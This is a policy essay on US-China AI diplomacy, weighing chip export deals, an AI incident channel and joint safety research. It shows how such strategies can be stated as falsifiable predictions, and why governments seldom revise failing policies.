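Satellite launches are a closer precedent for lifting restrictions in exchange for promises. In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. China earned money from the launches and wanted more of them. In August 1993 Clinton imposed sanctions over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, and these sanctions blocked several satellite exports. In October 1994 China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles above a certain range and payload, and the United States lifted the sanctions. American officials kept reporting Chinese help for Pakistan's missile programme, but it was mostly parts and know-how. The bargain seems to have changed only the most visible part of China's conduct.

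China also gained technical knowledge from the launches. A Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite crashed in February 1996, and engineers from two American companies, Loral and Hughes, helped to investigate this and earlier failures. The American government accused the companies of giving China advice about rockets without a licence. Loral later paid $20 million to settle, and Hughes paid $32 million. In 1998 Congress put satellites back under the export rules for weapons. European manufacturers responded by building satellites that contained no American parts, so China could still launch them, and American companies lost business.

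Export controls on satellites worked badly because Europe could supply what the United States withheld. No country outside the American alliance system can yet supply the best AI chips, so controls on those chips are more effective than the satellite controls were. That could change if Chinese chip manufacturing catches up.

### Chips for safety

One advantage of a "chips for safety" deal over the H200 licences is that it would ask the Chinese government for something in return. In the European and African cases, explicit rewards that the giver could withdraw worked better than open-ended generosity. China has shown in trade talks and in the satellite case that it will bargain over things it wants. Requirements to test models before release or report accidents would also threaten the Party far less than the human rights conditions of 1993 did.

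Singer still thinks Washington should reject such a deal. He points out that China has begun to invest more in AI safety without one, so the United States might be giving up chips for something it would get anyway. A deal could even do harm by teaching Beijing that it can trade safety measures for chips, which would give it a reason to delay the next measure until it gets an offer.

What Washington would have to offer has also become a problem. It allowed the H20 back into China in connection with magnets and licensed the H200 without any safety terms. The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". Beijing is turning down most of the H200s it could have, so Washington can now get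 little in return for them. It would probably have to offer Blackwell chips or chipmaking machines, which would do far more for Chinese AI. Former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger told Congress that even the H200 would "supercharge" China's military modernization.

The United States cannot take back a chip once it is delivered. Suppose it sells China 100,000 chips a year, each useful for five years, and China breaks the agreement after three. The United States could withhold the next year's 100,000, but China would still have 300,000 usable chips.

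Renting would avoid that problem, because the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can end a customer's access in an afternoon. The November rule treats such rentals as a loophole, but it also lets Washington license them. Washington could in principle make each licence depend on the customer repeating safety tests every year. Beijing might well refuse, for the same reason it refused the H20. Chinese companies would be training their best models on machines that Americans could switch off and possibly inspect.

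Beijing would also have to believe that Washington could deliver the chips it promised. The AI OVERWATCH Act, now part of the Senate's defence bill, would give Congress 30 days to block a chip export licence, according to Forkast. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) puts the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures become law as high as 65 percent. If the AI OVERWATCH Act is one of them, Congress could block chips that a president had promised China in return for safety measures.

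## How can an engagement strategy be stated so that it can be proved wrong?

Neither Howard Lutnick, who wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, nor Jake Sullivan, who wanted the largest possible American lead, said what would count as success. Supporters of either policy can therefore fit almost any news to it. A strategy is falsifiable only if its authors name in advance something that would count against it. A full statement of that kind has six parts:

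- the aim, including whether it concerns politics at home, conduct abroad or a shared danger
- the chain of steps that should lead from the policy to the aim
- an indicator and a date for each step
- the result to expect without the policy
- the cost the government will accept
- what the government will do if an indicator fails

Clinton's 1993 conditions on China's trade status had an aim, a deadline and a penalty, but no clear threshold, and he proved unwilling to impose the penalty. His 1997 list had only aims and starting points.

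Governments most easily forget to state how much they will give up for a policy and what they will do if it fails. Without a limit on what they will give up, a policy that achieves a little can always look worthwhile. Officials who see an indicator fail can also extend the deadline if they haven't settled the response in advance.

### Policies as experiments

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that officials say in advance what they will do if a reform fails. He had noticed that officials promote reforms as though they were certain to work, so evidence of failure threatens their careers. He wanted them to commit to solving a problem instead of to one solution. An official would announce that the government would try Policy A for five years and switch to Policy B if nothing had improved by then. A failed policy would do the official little harm, because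 the job was to keep trying until something worked.

Campbell's main example shows why the test also needs a good baseline. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955. Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered a crackdown on speeding, deaths fell to 284 the next year, and he credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross looked at more years and found that deaths had often risen or fallen by about as much without a crackdown. Some of the fall was also likely without it, because the year after a record is usually less extreme. Deaths in four neighbouring states fell too. But Connecticut's kept falling faster than theirs through 1959, and Campbell and Ross concluded that the crackdown had some effect.

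Governments often open talks with a rival when relations are unusually bad. Relations may then improve only because they are returning to their usual level, as Connecticut's deaths did, and supporters will credit the talks. Using several earlier years as the baseline, instead of the worst one, guards against this mistake.

Campbell also describes how recorded petty thefts rose sharply after Orlando Wilson reorganized the Chicago police. Wilson had predicted the rise, because his reform included better record-keeping. The new channel for AI incidents could likewise produce a rise in reported AI accidents in its first year. That would probably reflect better reporting rather than more dangerous AI, so the two governments should agree beforehand to count it in the channel's favour.

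Campbell also gave mock advice to "trapped" officials who could not risk an honest test. He told them to start in the worst possible year and to collect grateful testimonials from the people they had served. Diplomats do something similar when they call their own meeting candid and constructive, as American officials did after talks in Geneva.

### Finding the weak assumptions

A long chain of steps may contain dozens of assumptions, and a government can't monitor them all. At the end of the Cold War, RAND researchers developed a way to choose among assumptions for the US Army, which had based its plans on an enemy that was disappearing. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its failure would force the organization to change its plans, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period of the plan. The assumptions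 to watch are those that meet both tests, which Dewar calls "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" in a later book.

For each such assumption, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show it becoming more or less likely to fail. They also look for shaping actions, which they take to try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare them for its failure. Someone planning a picnic can't shape the weather, but can hedge by clearing a space indoors.

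Dewar and colleagues give the example of Shell, an oil company that was considering a very expensive platform for a North Sea gas field. The plan assumed that gas prices would stay high, which depended partly on an informal agreement among European countries to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their market. A thaw in relations could end that agreement, so Shell's planners asked who might lead a reform of the Soviet economy. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, who ran scenario planning at Shell, so it may be tidier than the actual events. Still, the planners were watching for a specific event that would have hurt a specific investment, and most governments were less specific about their hopes for trade.

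Under this method, planners can wait for a signpost before they act only if the warning will come early enough for the action to work. Germany's gas policy failed that test. It rested on the assumption that Russia would keep supplying gas, and Germany had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by sea. Germany opened its first in December 2022, more than three months after Nord Stream stopped. On AI, Washington can wait to see whether a dialogue fails before leaving it, but it can't recall chips, so any limit on the number sold has to be in place before the first shipment.

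RAND researchers have since applied the method to rival policies as well as single plans. In *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*, Lempert, Trujillo and colleagues used it to compare competing approaches to terrorism.

### Making the prediction precise

Even a well-chosen assumption is useless if nobody can tell whether it has failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades collecting and scoring experts' predictions about world politics. He and his co-authors point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10 to a 90 percent chance (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). Forecasters whose predictions fail also have two standard excuses: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. George W. Bush's claim that "time is on our side" left room for the second excuse because it gave no date.

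Tetlock's remedy is the forecasting tournament, in which people give numerical probabilities for events with clear definitions and deadlines. The organizers score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. In a tournament run by the American intelligence community from 2011, Tetlock's team combined many people's forecasts, and 86 percent of its daily forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. Tetlock and colleagues also want opposing camps in policy disputes to make "reputational bets", in which each side agrees beforehand on which results should change its mind.

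The tournaments depend on good questions. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, observe that "every policy is a prediction" and propose a test of whether the prediction is stated clearly. A clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will the talks make progress?" fails this test. "Will the two governments hold a joint drill by 31 December 2027?" is much better, but the clairvoyant would still ask what counts as a drill. A drill could be defined as an exercise in which officials at both ends of the channel exchange messages about an invented accident.

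A precise question may still be a poor test. A forecaster who gives a 95 percent chance that the two countries will meet again scores very well when they do, but the result doesn't show whether meetings make anyone safer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative questions. They asked 24 experts and skilled forecasters which events would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their views. Among questions that will be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. Eight people is a very small group, and they were predicting how they would change their minds, which may differ from what they actually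 do. But a government could copy the procedure before choosing its indicators.

Estimating what would happen without the policy is harder. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) extend a measure's past trend and then look for departures from it. Trade between the United States and China in 2019, for example, was $109 billion below the trend from earlier years. A gap of that size shows that something changed, but finding the cause takes a comparison of the kind Campbell made with Connecticut's neighbours, such as China's trade with countries that had not raised tariffs on it.

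### How far one result should move a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice of indicator matters. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the incident channel will change how the two governments behave in an emergency. The indicator is whether they use the channel in a real incident or a joint drill within 12 months. The official puts the chance of that at 60 percent if the theory is true and 20 percent if it is false, since the governments might still hold a drill for show.

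The theory is true and the indicator succeeds in 0.3 × 0.6 = 18 percent of cases, and the theory is false but the indicator still succeeds in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 percent. If the governments use the channel, the official's belief in the theory should therefore rise from 30 percent to 18 / (18 + 14), or about 56 percent. If they don't, the indicator has failed, which happens with a true theory in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 percent of cases and with a false one in 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 percent, so belief should fall to 12 / (12 + 56), or about 18 percent.

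Now suppose the official predicts only that "the talks will make progress". Almost any meeting would count as progress, so the prediction has a 95 percent chance of coming true if the theory is right and a 90 percent chance if it is wrong.

| Prediction | Overall chance of success | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governments use the channel within 12 months | 32% | 56% | 18% |
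| The talks will make progress | 92% | 31% | 18% |

Failure would lower belief in the theory by the same amount in both cases, but the vague prediction rarely fails, and its success raises belief by only about one percentage point. The average distance belief will move, counting both outcomes, is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (*a* − *b*), where *p* is the starting belief and *a* and *b* are the chances of success if the theory is true and if it is false. That gives about 17 percentage points for the precise prediction and 2 for the vague one. The two predictions differ only in the gap between *a* and *b*, so a good indicator is an event that is much more likely if the policy works than if it doesn't.

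The probabilities after the two possible results, 56 and 18 percent, also have to average to the original 30 when weighted by how likely each result is. An official who would count a used channel as evidence of success therefore has to count an unused one as evidence against it, rather than as proof that there were no accidents.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe a view in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, and give Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear agreement as an example. On this view a one-off event can have a probability, which some people dispute. Officials had to act on some belief about whether Iran would comply, whether or not they wrote it down. Writing down a probability lets colleagues ask why it is 30 percent and not 10, though it doesn't make the estimate accurate.

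How the official should respond to a failure depends on the downside of keeping the channel open. Suppose a working channel has a benefit of 10 units and keeping it for another year has a downside of 2. It is then worth keeping while the official's belief that it works stays above 20 percent. Each failure halves the odds, so one failure would lower that belief from 30 percent to about 18, which is enough reason to end or change the channel. If the downside is only half a unit, the threshold is 5 percent. Further failures would lower belief to about 10, 5.1 and 2.6 percent, so the official could reasonably carry on until the fourth. By this reasoning, the official could continue talks with little downside through several bad years, but not large chip sales.

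### Four statements on the same test

The four model statements below use the same three dates. One covers restriction, because withholding chips also relies on predictions that could prove wrong. The targets and percentages are invented unless the text gives a source. A real government would get separate estimates from supporters and sceptics before starting a strategy.

#### Talks

The aim is to keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack, which is a shared danger.

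| Step | Indicator | Date | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governments build a working channel | Both name an office to run it and accept one definition of an incident | 30 June 2027 | 90% | 60% |
| Officials use it | A warning about a real incident, or a joint drill | 31 December 2027 | 60% | 20% |
| Warnings inform decisions | One side asks a question about a real incident and gets a technical answer within a day | 31 December 2028 | 40% | 10% |

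Without the channel, Washington would expect to learn of Chinese AI accidents only from its own intelligence or the press. Using the channel takes staff time and risks revealing a weakness. It does not involve chips, which the United States kept out of its September proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

If nobody used the channel by the end of 2027, Washington would move it from trade negotiators to officials who handle cyberattacks, and would propose a drill within six months. After a second failure, it would end the high-level meetings and keep only a telephone line.

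EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the first step was still open in mid-November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices" for testing models before release. He is predicting an activity rather than a result, so the prediction would need its own indicator, such as a later change in one side's tests.

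#### Joint research

The aim is for Chinese developers to use safety tests they would not otherwise have used. Suppose 20 Chinese companies and laboratories want to join a series of workshops that has room for ten, and the organizers choose the ten by lottery. Campbell recommended lotteries as a fair way to share out something scarce, and cited the trials of the Salk polio vaccine, when there was not enough vaccine for every child.

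| Step | Indicator | Date | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists produce something usable | The workshops publish a test that outsiders can run | 30 June 2027 | 80% | 70% |
| Companies adopt it | At least four more winners than losers of the lottery publish results from the test | 31 December 2027 | 50% | 10% |
| Results affect releases | A winner delays or changes a model and cites the test | 31 December 2028 | 40% | 15% |

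This statement has the best baseline of the four statements because the losers of the lottery show what would have happened without the workshops. With only 20 participants, luck can still produce a gap, so the threshold is as high as four. If the workshops had no effect, a gap that large would appear less than a tenth of the time. The losers may also learn the test from the winners, which would make the workshops look less useful than they were.

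Joint work may make Chinese models more capable, so the organizers would drop any project whose methods raised scores on tests of general ability or that needed shared chips. If companies don't adopt the test, the American side would publish its safety methods for anyone to use and limit joint work to verification tools.

#### Looser chip controls

The aim is a Chinese rule that developers must test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release.

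| Step | Indicator | Date | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies buy the chips | 50,000 H200s or similar chips arrive | 30 June 2027 | 80% | 40% |
| They come to rely on them | American chips supply over half of the computing power that the five largest buyers add in 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 60% | 20% |
| Beijing responds | China adopts the rule after Washington makes further sales depend on it | 31 December 2028 | 50% | 20% |

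Without the sales, China would use its own chips along with smuggled and rented ones. It might still adopt the rule for its own reasons, which is why the figure in the last row is 20 percent. The drawback of the sales is that China gains computing power. Washington would limit that gain by licensing chips in batches of 50,000 and approving a new batch only after the latest indicator had been met. If an indicator was not met, Washington would go back to refusing licences.

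If Washington had published the first step in January 2026 with a deadline at the end of the year, the policy would now be failing that test, because very few of the chips it licensed have arrived. The theory assumed that Beijing would allow the purchases, so a supporter who replied that Beijing had blocked them would be conceding that the assumption was wrong.

#### Restriction

The aim is to delay dangerous Chinese AI for long enough that other countries can prepare.

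| Step | Indicator | Date | Chance if the theory is true | Chance if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less American computing power reaches China | Outside estimates of smuggled and rented chips fall to half their 2026 level | 30 June 2027 | 70% | 40% |
| Chinese models fall further behind | The best Chinese model takes at least 12 months to match the best American scores on a fixed set of tests | 31 December 2027 | 50% | 15% |
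| The United States uses the time | Software owners repair serious flaws found by an American model before any Chinese model can find them | 31 December 2028 | 70% | 40% |

A group of US senators estimates the present gap at six to nine months, so the second step requires it to grow. The weakest part of this statement is its estimate of what would happen without the controls. Supporters might say the gap would shrink to three months, while opponents might say it would stay the same, and there is no comparison group to show who is right. The downsides of the controls are lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry. Washington would consider them too great if Chinese companies began making a million chips a year as good as the H200.

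Separate steps also help diagnose a failure. If smuggling continues and the gap doesn't grow, the controls need better enforcement. If smuggling falls by half and the gap still doesn't grow, computing power matters less than the theory assumed. In that case, Washington should stop adding older chips to the list and spend more on protecting American software.

### Diplomacy needs ambiguity

Diplomats have good reason to dislike published tests. Governments often reach agreement because vague wording lets each of them describe the deal differently at home. A public deadline can also make compliance humiliating, as Clinton argued when he dropped his conditions in 1994.

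Even when an agreement is vague, each government can make an exact private prediction about it. The United States could sign a loosely worded text with China and, on the same day, give a congressional committee a sealed statement of what it expects to happen and by when. Governments already make confidential forecasts that someone later scores. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a forecasting tournament that the British government runs for its own staff.

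Voters can't use a sealed statement to judge a policy, and a committee controlled by the president's party may not want to open it. The statement is also likely to leak, and a leaked deadline is more embarrassing than a published one. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the aim, the cost limit and the review date, and to keep the indicators confidential until then.

### A rival can game the indicator

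If Beijing knows that Washington will count joint drills, it can hold one and change nothing else. In the invented example, suppose this raises the chance of a drill from 20 to 50 percent if the theory is false. A drill would then raise confidence in the theory from 30 percent to only 34 percent, instead of 56. Campbell expected the same problem at home, where officials would work to improve the measure instead of solving the problem it was meant to track.

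Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to fake, and advise using several for each assumption. A surprise drill is harder to stage than a scheduled one, and an answer to a technical question is harder still to fake, because American engineers can check whether it makes sense. If the governments also succeeded on a second indicator as informative as the first, belief would rise from 56 to about 79 percent, but only if the two indicators can fail separately. A government willing to stage one event may well stage both, in which case the second adds almost no evidence.

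American officials have as much reason as Chinese officials to game the test, since they will want their own policy to pass. The two verdicts on Geneva show how easily people can choose a standard after the event. Campbell wanted the political opposition to add indicators, with the records open to both parties and jointly audited. For AI policy, supporters and sceptics could each name half of a panel that rules on whether an indicator has been met. Forecasts need similar protection because, as Page and colleagues warn, people may skew their predictions to favour the policy they want.

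Even an honest panel may not produce agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find questions that would settle a dispute between people who were very worried about AI and people who were not. The worried group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and AI systems that visibly sought power. Answering one group's questions would often not have changed the other's mind. Each side of the engagement debate should therefore choose at least one indicator and say what it would conclude if the result contradicted its view.

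### Rare disasters leave little to observe

An incident channel is meant to prevent a disaster that might not happen even without it. Suppose a working channel would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to half a percent. After ten years without a disaster, someone who started out thinking there was a 30 percent chance that the channel worked should raise that to only 31 percent. A decade without a disaster is therefore no better a test of the strategy than the prediction that talks will make progress.

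Drills and near misses help test a strategy because they happen more often than disasters. It also helps to ask good forecasters to estimate the danger before and after a policy begins. Nobody can score those estimates against events for many years, so *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring instead, in which skilled forecasters earn points for predicting one another's judgments. To do well, each has to work out what other careful people would conclude from the same evidence.

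A method that rewards agreement can mislead, because careful people can all make the same mistake, especially about a kind of accident that has never occurred. Drills can mislead too, because officials who answer within an hour during an exercise may stay silent in a real emergency, as the Chinese military did during the balloon crisis.

### Early signs and slow effects

Early indicators can be wrong in both directions. In 2000, China's village elections looked like a first step toward democracy, but democracy did not follow. A policy that works slowly can also fail an early test. Suppose the incident channel needs three years to win officials' trust, so the chance that it is used in the first 12 months is 25 percent if the theory is true and 20 percent if it is false. If it goes unused, belief in the theory should fall only from 30 percent to about 29 percent, so ending the policy on that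 evidence would be a mistake.

It is better to test a strategy against near-term forecasts than to wait for the final result, because forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look. Scoblic and Tetlock report that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away. They suggest replacing one distant question with several near-term ones, varied enough that no single surprise decides the outcome. For a future in which China becomes the leading power, their examples include control of a disputed island, economic growth above 10 percent and the size of a Chinese television network's audience in Africa. If most of the answers point the same way, a government has reason to reconsider its strategy before the distant question is settled.

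A cluster of questions works only if they are connected to the distant outcome, and for a new technology there are no past cases to check this against. Supporters of a slow policy can also keep saying that the signs are not due yet. They may be right, but they should say when the first sign is due and limit what the government spends before then. They also have to accept that an early success, such as a friendly first meeting, is as weak a test of the policy as an early failure would be.

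## Why are such strategies so seldom revised?

A government can see that a policy is missing its targets and still keep it for years. American engagement with China outlasted the Tiananmen killings of 1989, a military crisis over Taiwan in 1996 and China's detention of an American spy plane's crew in 2001. As late as 2015 the official US national security strategy welcomed "the rise of a stable, peaceful, and prosperous China". The next one, in 2017, called China a "revisionist power", as *The End of Engagement* recounts. This change came even though nothing China did in those two years shocked Americans as much as Tiananmen had.

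### How experts explain a failed forecast

Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave more than 80,000 probabilities, mostly for events one, three or five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. The book became famous for showing how badly experts forecast, though *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper using the same data, says reviewers often exaggerated this. Tetlock also studied what the experts did when they were wrong.

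He asked some of them to say in advance how likely an outcome was if their own view of a country was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. From their answers he used the arithmetic in the incident channel example to calculate how far each expert's confidence should move once the outcome was known. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, moved about 59 percent of that distance when a result surprised them. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, moved about 19 percent, according to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. If the evidence should have cut someone's confidence from 60 percent to 30, a typical fox would have stopped at about 42 percent and a typical hedgehog at about 54. In some exercises, the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

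Many experts defended their theories by explaining why their forecasts had failed. Both sides of the argument over China often use three of the defences Tetlock catalogued.

One reason is that the predicted event nearly happened. Orville Schell, who had studied China for half a century and supported engagement, called it "a chance worth taking" and said that things might have worked out very differently at many points (Schell 2020, *The Death of Engagement*). Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, suggested that engagement may even have been working. He told the journalist Bob Davis that Xi Jinping cracked down because he felt the Party was losing control to entrepreneurs (Davis 2025, *What Happened to "Engagement" with China?*). Critics of engagement can also point to a near miss. David Shambaugh, a China scholar at George Washington University, writes that after Tiananmen George H.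 W. Bush chose not to squeeze the regime "harder so that it might actually collapse".

Another defence is that only the timing was wrong. In 2001 the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted in *The Coming Collapse of China* that the Communist Party would fall within about a decade. He thought that joining the WTO could set off the crisis, because imports would force inefficient firms to cut jobs, according to a review, *China and the WTO* (2002). Clinton had expected the same trade to open up the political system. In an article that Chang's website dates to 29 December 2011, Chang admitted his mistake but said he was off by only a year. According to Wikipedia's *The Coming Collapse of China*, he wrote that the Party "will fall in 2012" and added "Bet on it". *Is China Cracking Up?* (American Diplomacy, 2015) reports that he was still updating his timetable without changing the prediction. Chang did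 at least give dates, whereas George W. Bush gave none when he said "time is on our side".

The third defence is that the theory was sound but its conditions were not met. Nye (2024), a political scientist who had served in the Clinton administration, traces the end of engagement to the 2008 financial crisis, when Chinese elites concluded that America was in decline. Schell blames Hu Jintao's inattention and Xi's belligerence. On these accounts, engagement needed an America that China admired and a flexible Chinese leader, but Clinton listed neither condition when he asked Congress for its vote. People who favoured pressure can likewise say that their policy was never fairly tried. The historian John Pomfret, whom Schell cites, thought Jimmy Carter's officials were "oblivious to their leverage" over China.

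Any of these explanations may be true. A 2013 Party directive known as Document No. 9 warned officials against Western constitutional democracy and civil society. This supports Gates's claim that the leadership was afraid, but it doesn't show that the Party was close to losing control. One way to check such explanations is to see whether the people who offer them reason the same way about their successes. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they were almost right, but those whose forecasts came true seldom said they were almost wrong. Someone who believes that China nearly liberalized should also consider whether Taiwan came close to staying authoritarian.

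### New experts, new policy

If experts seldom change their minds, a policy may not change until different experts gain influence. The sociologist McCourt (2022) argues in *Knowledge Communities in US Foreign Policy Making* that this is largely how engagement ended. Between late 2016 and early 2022 he interviewed 134 American specialists on China, including former officials, academics and think tank researchers. They fell into two camps, which he calls "engagers" and "anti-engagers".

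The camps disagreed about China and about who counted as an expert on it. Engagers valued fluent Chinese, years spent in the country and contacts there. Their opponents, many of whom came from the military and intelligence services, thought those contacts had biased the engagers. The dispute was also personal, because engagers were defending their life's work and some critics felt that their views had held back their careers and that events had proved them right.

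By 2017 the critics' arguments were at least a decade old. James Mann and the economist Peter Navarro had testified on the same day to a congressional commission on China ten years earlier. Navarro later became a White House adviser under Trump, reportedly because Trump's son-in-law had found one of his books through an Internet search. Officials inside the government had also been pressing for change. In 2016 Obama's defense secretary described China as a great power competitor, and the White House told the Pentagon to stop using the phrase. Under Trump, that description became the basis of official strategy. The new administration also stopped consulting the main business groups, which had supported engagement since the 1990s.

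McCourt explains well how the change happened and why it was so abrupt. He is less convincing when he plays down engagement's results as a cause. His interviewees included people who had just won or lost a long argument over engagement, so they were not neutral witnesses, and he found many of them through other interviewees. Joe Biden also kept the tougher policy after bringing in a new team in 2021. McCourt has a partial answer, since Biden's senior official for Asia, Kurt Campbell, had published a criticism of engagement in 2018. But McCourt thinks Hillary Clinton would probably have taken a harder line too had she won in 2016. If so, Trump's election had more effect on when and how suddenly engagement ended than on whether it ended.

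### China's conduct or China's power

Shambaugh puts the main cause in Beijing. In *Breaking the Engagement* (2025), he argues that China's behaviour under Xi, who took power in 2012, drove away the Americans who had defended the relationship. The state restricted the work of businesspeople, scholars and charities, the groups that had long lobbied Washington for better ties. Davis cites Shambaugh's figures for foreign non-governmental organizations registered in China, which fell from more than 7,000 in 2016 to fewer than 400 in 2018. (A law that took effect in 2017 required them to register with the police, so the two figures may not count the same thing.)

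Sergeant (2025), in *Book Review*, suggests that China's growing power may be a better explanation. On this view, the United States would have turned against any country able to challenge it around the world, whoever led that country.

Several comparisons help to separate the explanations:

- In 1989 China behaved appallingly but was poor and weak, and engagement survived. Conduct alone was therefore not enough, although Washington also still wanted China's help against the Soviet Union.
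- China's power had grown steadily for decades, so power alone doesn't explain why the policy changed in 2017.
- India has also grown fast, and Washington has courted it. Growing power seems to alarm Americans mainly when it belongs to a state they already distrust.
- Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018, and the EU called China a "systemic rival" in 2019. Changes among American experts can't fully explain either decision. Australia had been far weaker than China for years, so its change fits China's conduct better than a shift in power.

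These comparisons favour a combined explanation, in which China's conduct made engagement hard to defend, its power made that conduct matter more, and an election brought in people who were ready to act. The first two causes are hard to separate because power can change conduct. Schell quotes a Chinese general explaining his country's new assertiveness: "We were weak. Now we are strong." A clearer test may come if a more accommodating leader succeeds Xi while China remains just as strong. If American policy still doesn't soften, China's power or American interests in confrontation will look like a better explanation than China's conduct.

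### Who gains when a policy continues

A policy that harms a country overall can still have determined defenders. Suppose a trade policy earns ten companies $500 million each and does $6 billion of harm, spread evenly over 300 million people. The country loses $1 billion overall, but the harm to each person is only $20. The companies will hire lobbyists to defend the policy, and most of the public will never hear about it.

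American business had that kind of stake in China by 1994. When Secretary of State Warren Christopher went to Beijing that year to press for progress on human rights, Premier Li Peng told him that American executives were lobbying their government to back down. According to Davis, Li named General Electric, AT&T and Goldman Sachs. Clinton dropped his conditions soon afterward. The lobbying influenced Clinton, and China also learned from it that he might not carry out his threat.

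Business support for engagement can fade. Many American companies struggled to make money in China or lost trade secrets there. In 2024, only 47 percent of companies surveyed by the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai were optimistic about the next five years, the lowest share since the survey began in 1999. Davis thinks this disenchantment was a big reason engagement weakened, and faults Shambaugh for paying too little attention to business.

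Some people also gain from confrontation. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military threats, funded think tanks that examined a possible war with China. In 2010 one of them published "AirSea Battle", a plan for how the US Navy and Air Force could fight together in the western Pacific. The plan gave both services reasons to ask for new weapons. A former State Department official told McCourt that agencies such as the FBI had been "on a leash" until Trump let them act against China. The commission that heard Mann and Navarro exists to look for security risks in trade with China, so it is unlikely to report that there are none.

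People with a stake in a policy can still be right about it. The Pentagon-funded analysts said early on that China's military build-up would threaten American forces, and most of Washington now agrees with them. The danger is that funders pay for research when it supports their budgets or sales. In AI policy, organizations that run dialogues with Chinese scientists need the dialogues to continue, and Nvidia needs customers, so neither is a good judge of the policy it favors.

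### Four ways to force a review

The people closest to a policy rarely volunteer to end it, so governments sometimes write rules that require a review. These reviews have had mixed results.

#### An expiry date

In 2003 the US Congress banned imports from Burma, then under military rule, with a sunset clause that would end the ban after a year unless Congress renewed it. Congress routinely renewed it every year through 2012. By then the generals had handed power to a partly civilian government, which freed hundreds of political prisoners, and in July 2013 Congress let the ban lapse. The clause led to a revision without anyone having to campaign for repeal, which would have been harder than leaving the ban in place.

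#### Certification

Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, Pakistan could receive most American aid only if the president certified each year that it did not have a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and then George H. W. Bush did so through 1989, although American intelligence was following Pakistan's progress toward a bomb. Pakistan was then helping the United States arm Afghans fighting the Soviet army. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify and most aid stopped. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

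The certificate was a formality as long as Washington needed Pakistan, and the policy collapsed when that need ended. A president who wants to continue a policy should not be the one who certifies that it deserves to continue.

#### Automatic return of restrictions

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a "snapback" provision. If a participating state complained to the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China therefore couldn't veto the return of sanctions.

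Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, partly because it was due to expire in less than two months. The sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them, and Iran said a new arrangement for nuclear inspections was void. Little of the agreement was left by then, since the United States had abandoned it in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The snapback restored sanctions as designed, but it ended what remained of the agreement and did not bring Iran back into compliance.

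#### Outside evaluation

In 1999 the UN Security Council appointed independent experts to find out why its sanctions on UNITA were failing. UNITA was an Angolan rebel movement that bought weapons with diamonds. The experts' report in March 2000 accused the serving presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping the rebels. The Council set up further monitoring, and soon governments and diamond companies began work on a system to certify where diamonds came from. These steps revised how the sanctions were enforced but not their aim.

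A similar panel reported on North Korea from 2009, but its mandate needed regular renewal. In March 2024 Russia, which the panel was investigating over North Korean arms shipments, vetoed the renewal. The sanctions remained, but the official monitoring ended. An expiry date is useful for a policy, but it is dangerous for the body that monitors the policy, because a government under investigation may be able to block the renewal.

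### Who has to act

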